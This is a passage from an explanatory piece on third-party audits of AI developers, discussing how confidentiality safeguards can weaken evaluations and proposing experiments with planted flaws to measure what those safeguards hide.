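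Reviewing the auditors' queries for signs of theft could do more damage. Hurel and colleagues assign this review to the developer, but a developer that reads the queries learns the tests and can train its next model to pass them. Software could instead count each auditor's queries and flag unusual patterns without showing anyone the text.

Safeguards weaken audits most when they give the developer a say in the findings, by letting it approve reports, attend interviews or decide alone what counts as confidential. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator that hopes to get access again may soften its conclusions without being asked, and METR's admission about the wording of its OpenAI report shows that this risk is real.

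A safeguard that makes deep audits less effective also makes them deter less, so it could cost the regulator millions of dollars a year in extra audits, even if it seems free to the developer.

Auditors could measure how much the safeguards hide from them. A developer could plant a flaw in several copies of a model, then give half the copies to a team under the full safeguards and half to a team without them. It could also plant a harmless fake secret in the training records and see whether either team managed to smuggle it out. Britain's practice inspections at its own military sites were a partial precedent. No AI developer or evaluator appears to have published such a comparison, so both sides still negotiate mostly from guesses about how much the safeguards protect and how much they hide.
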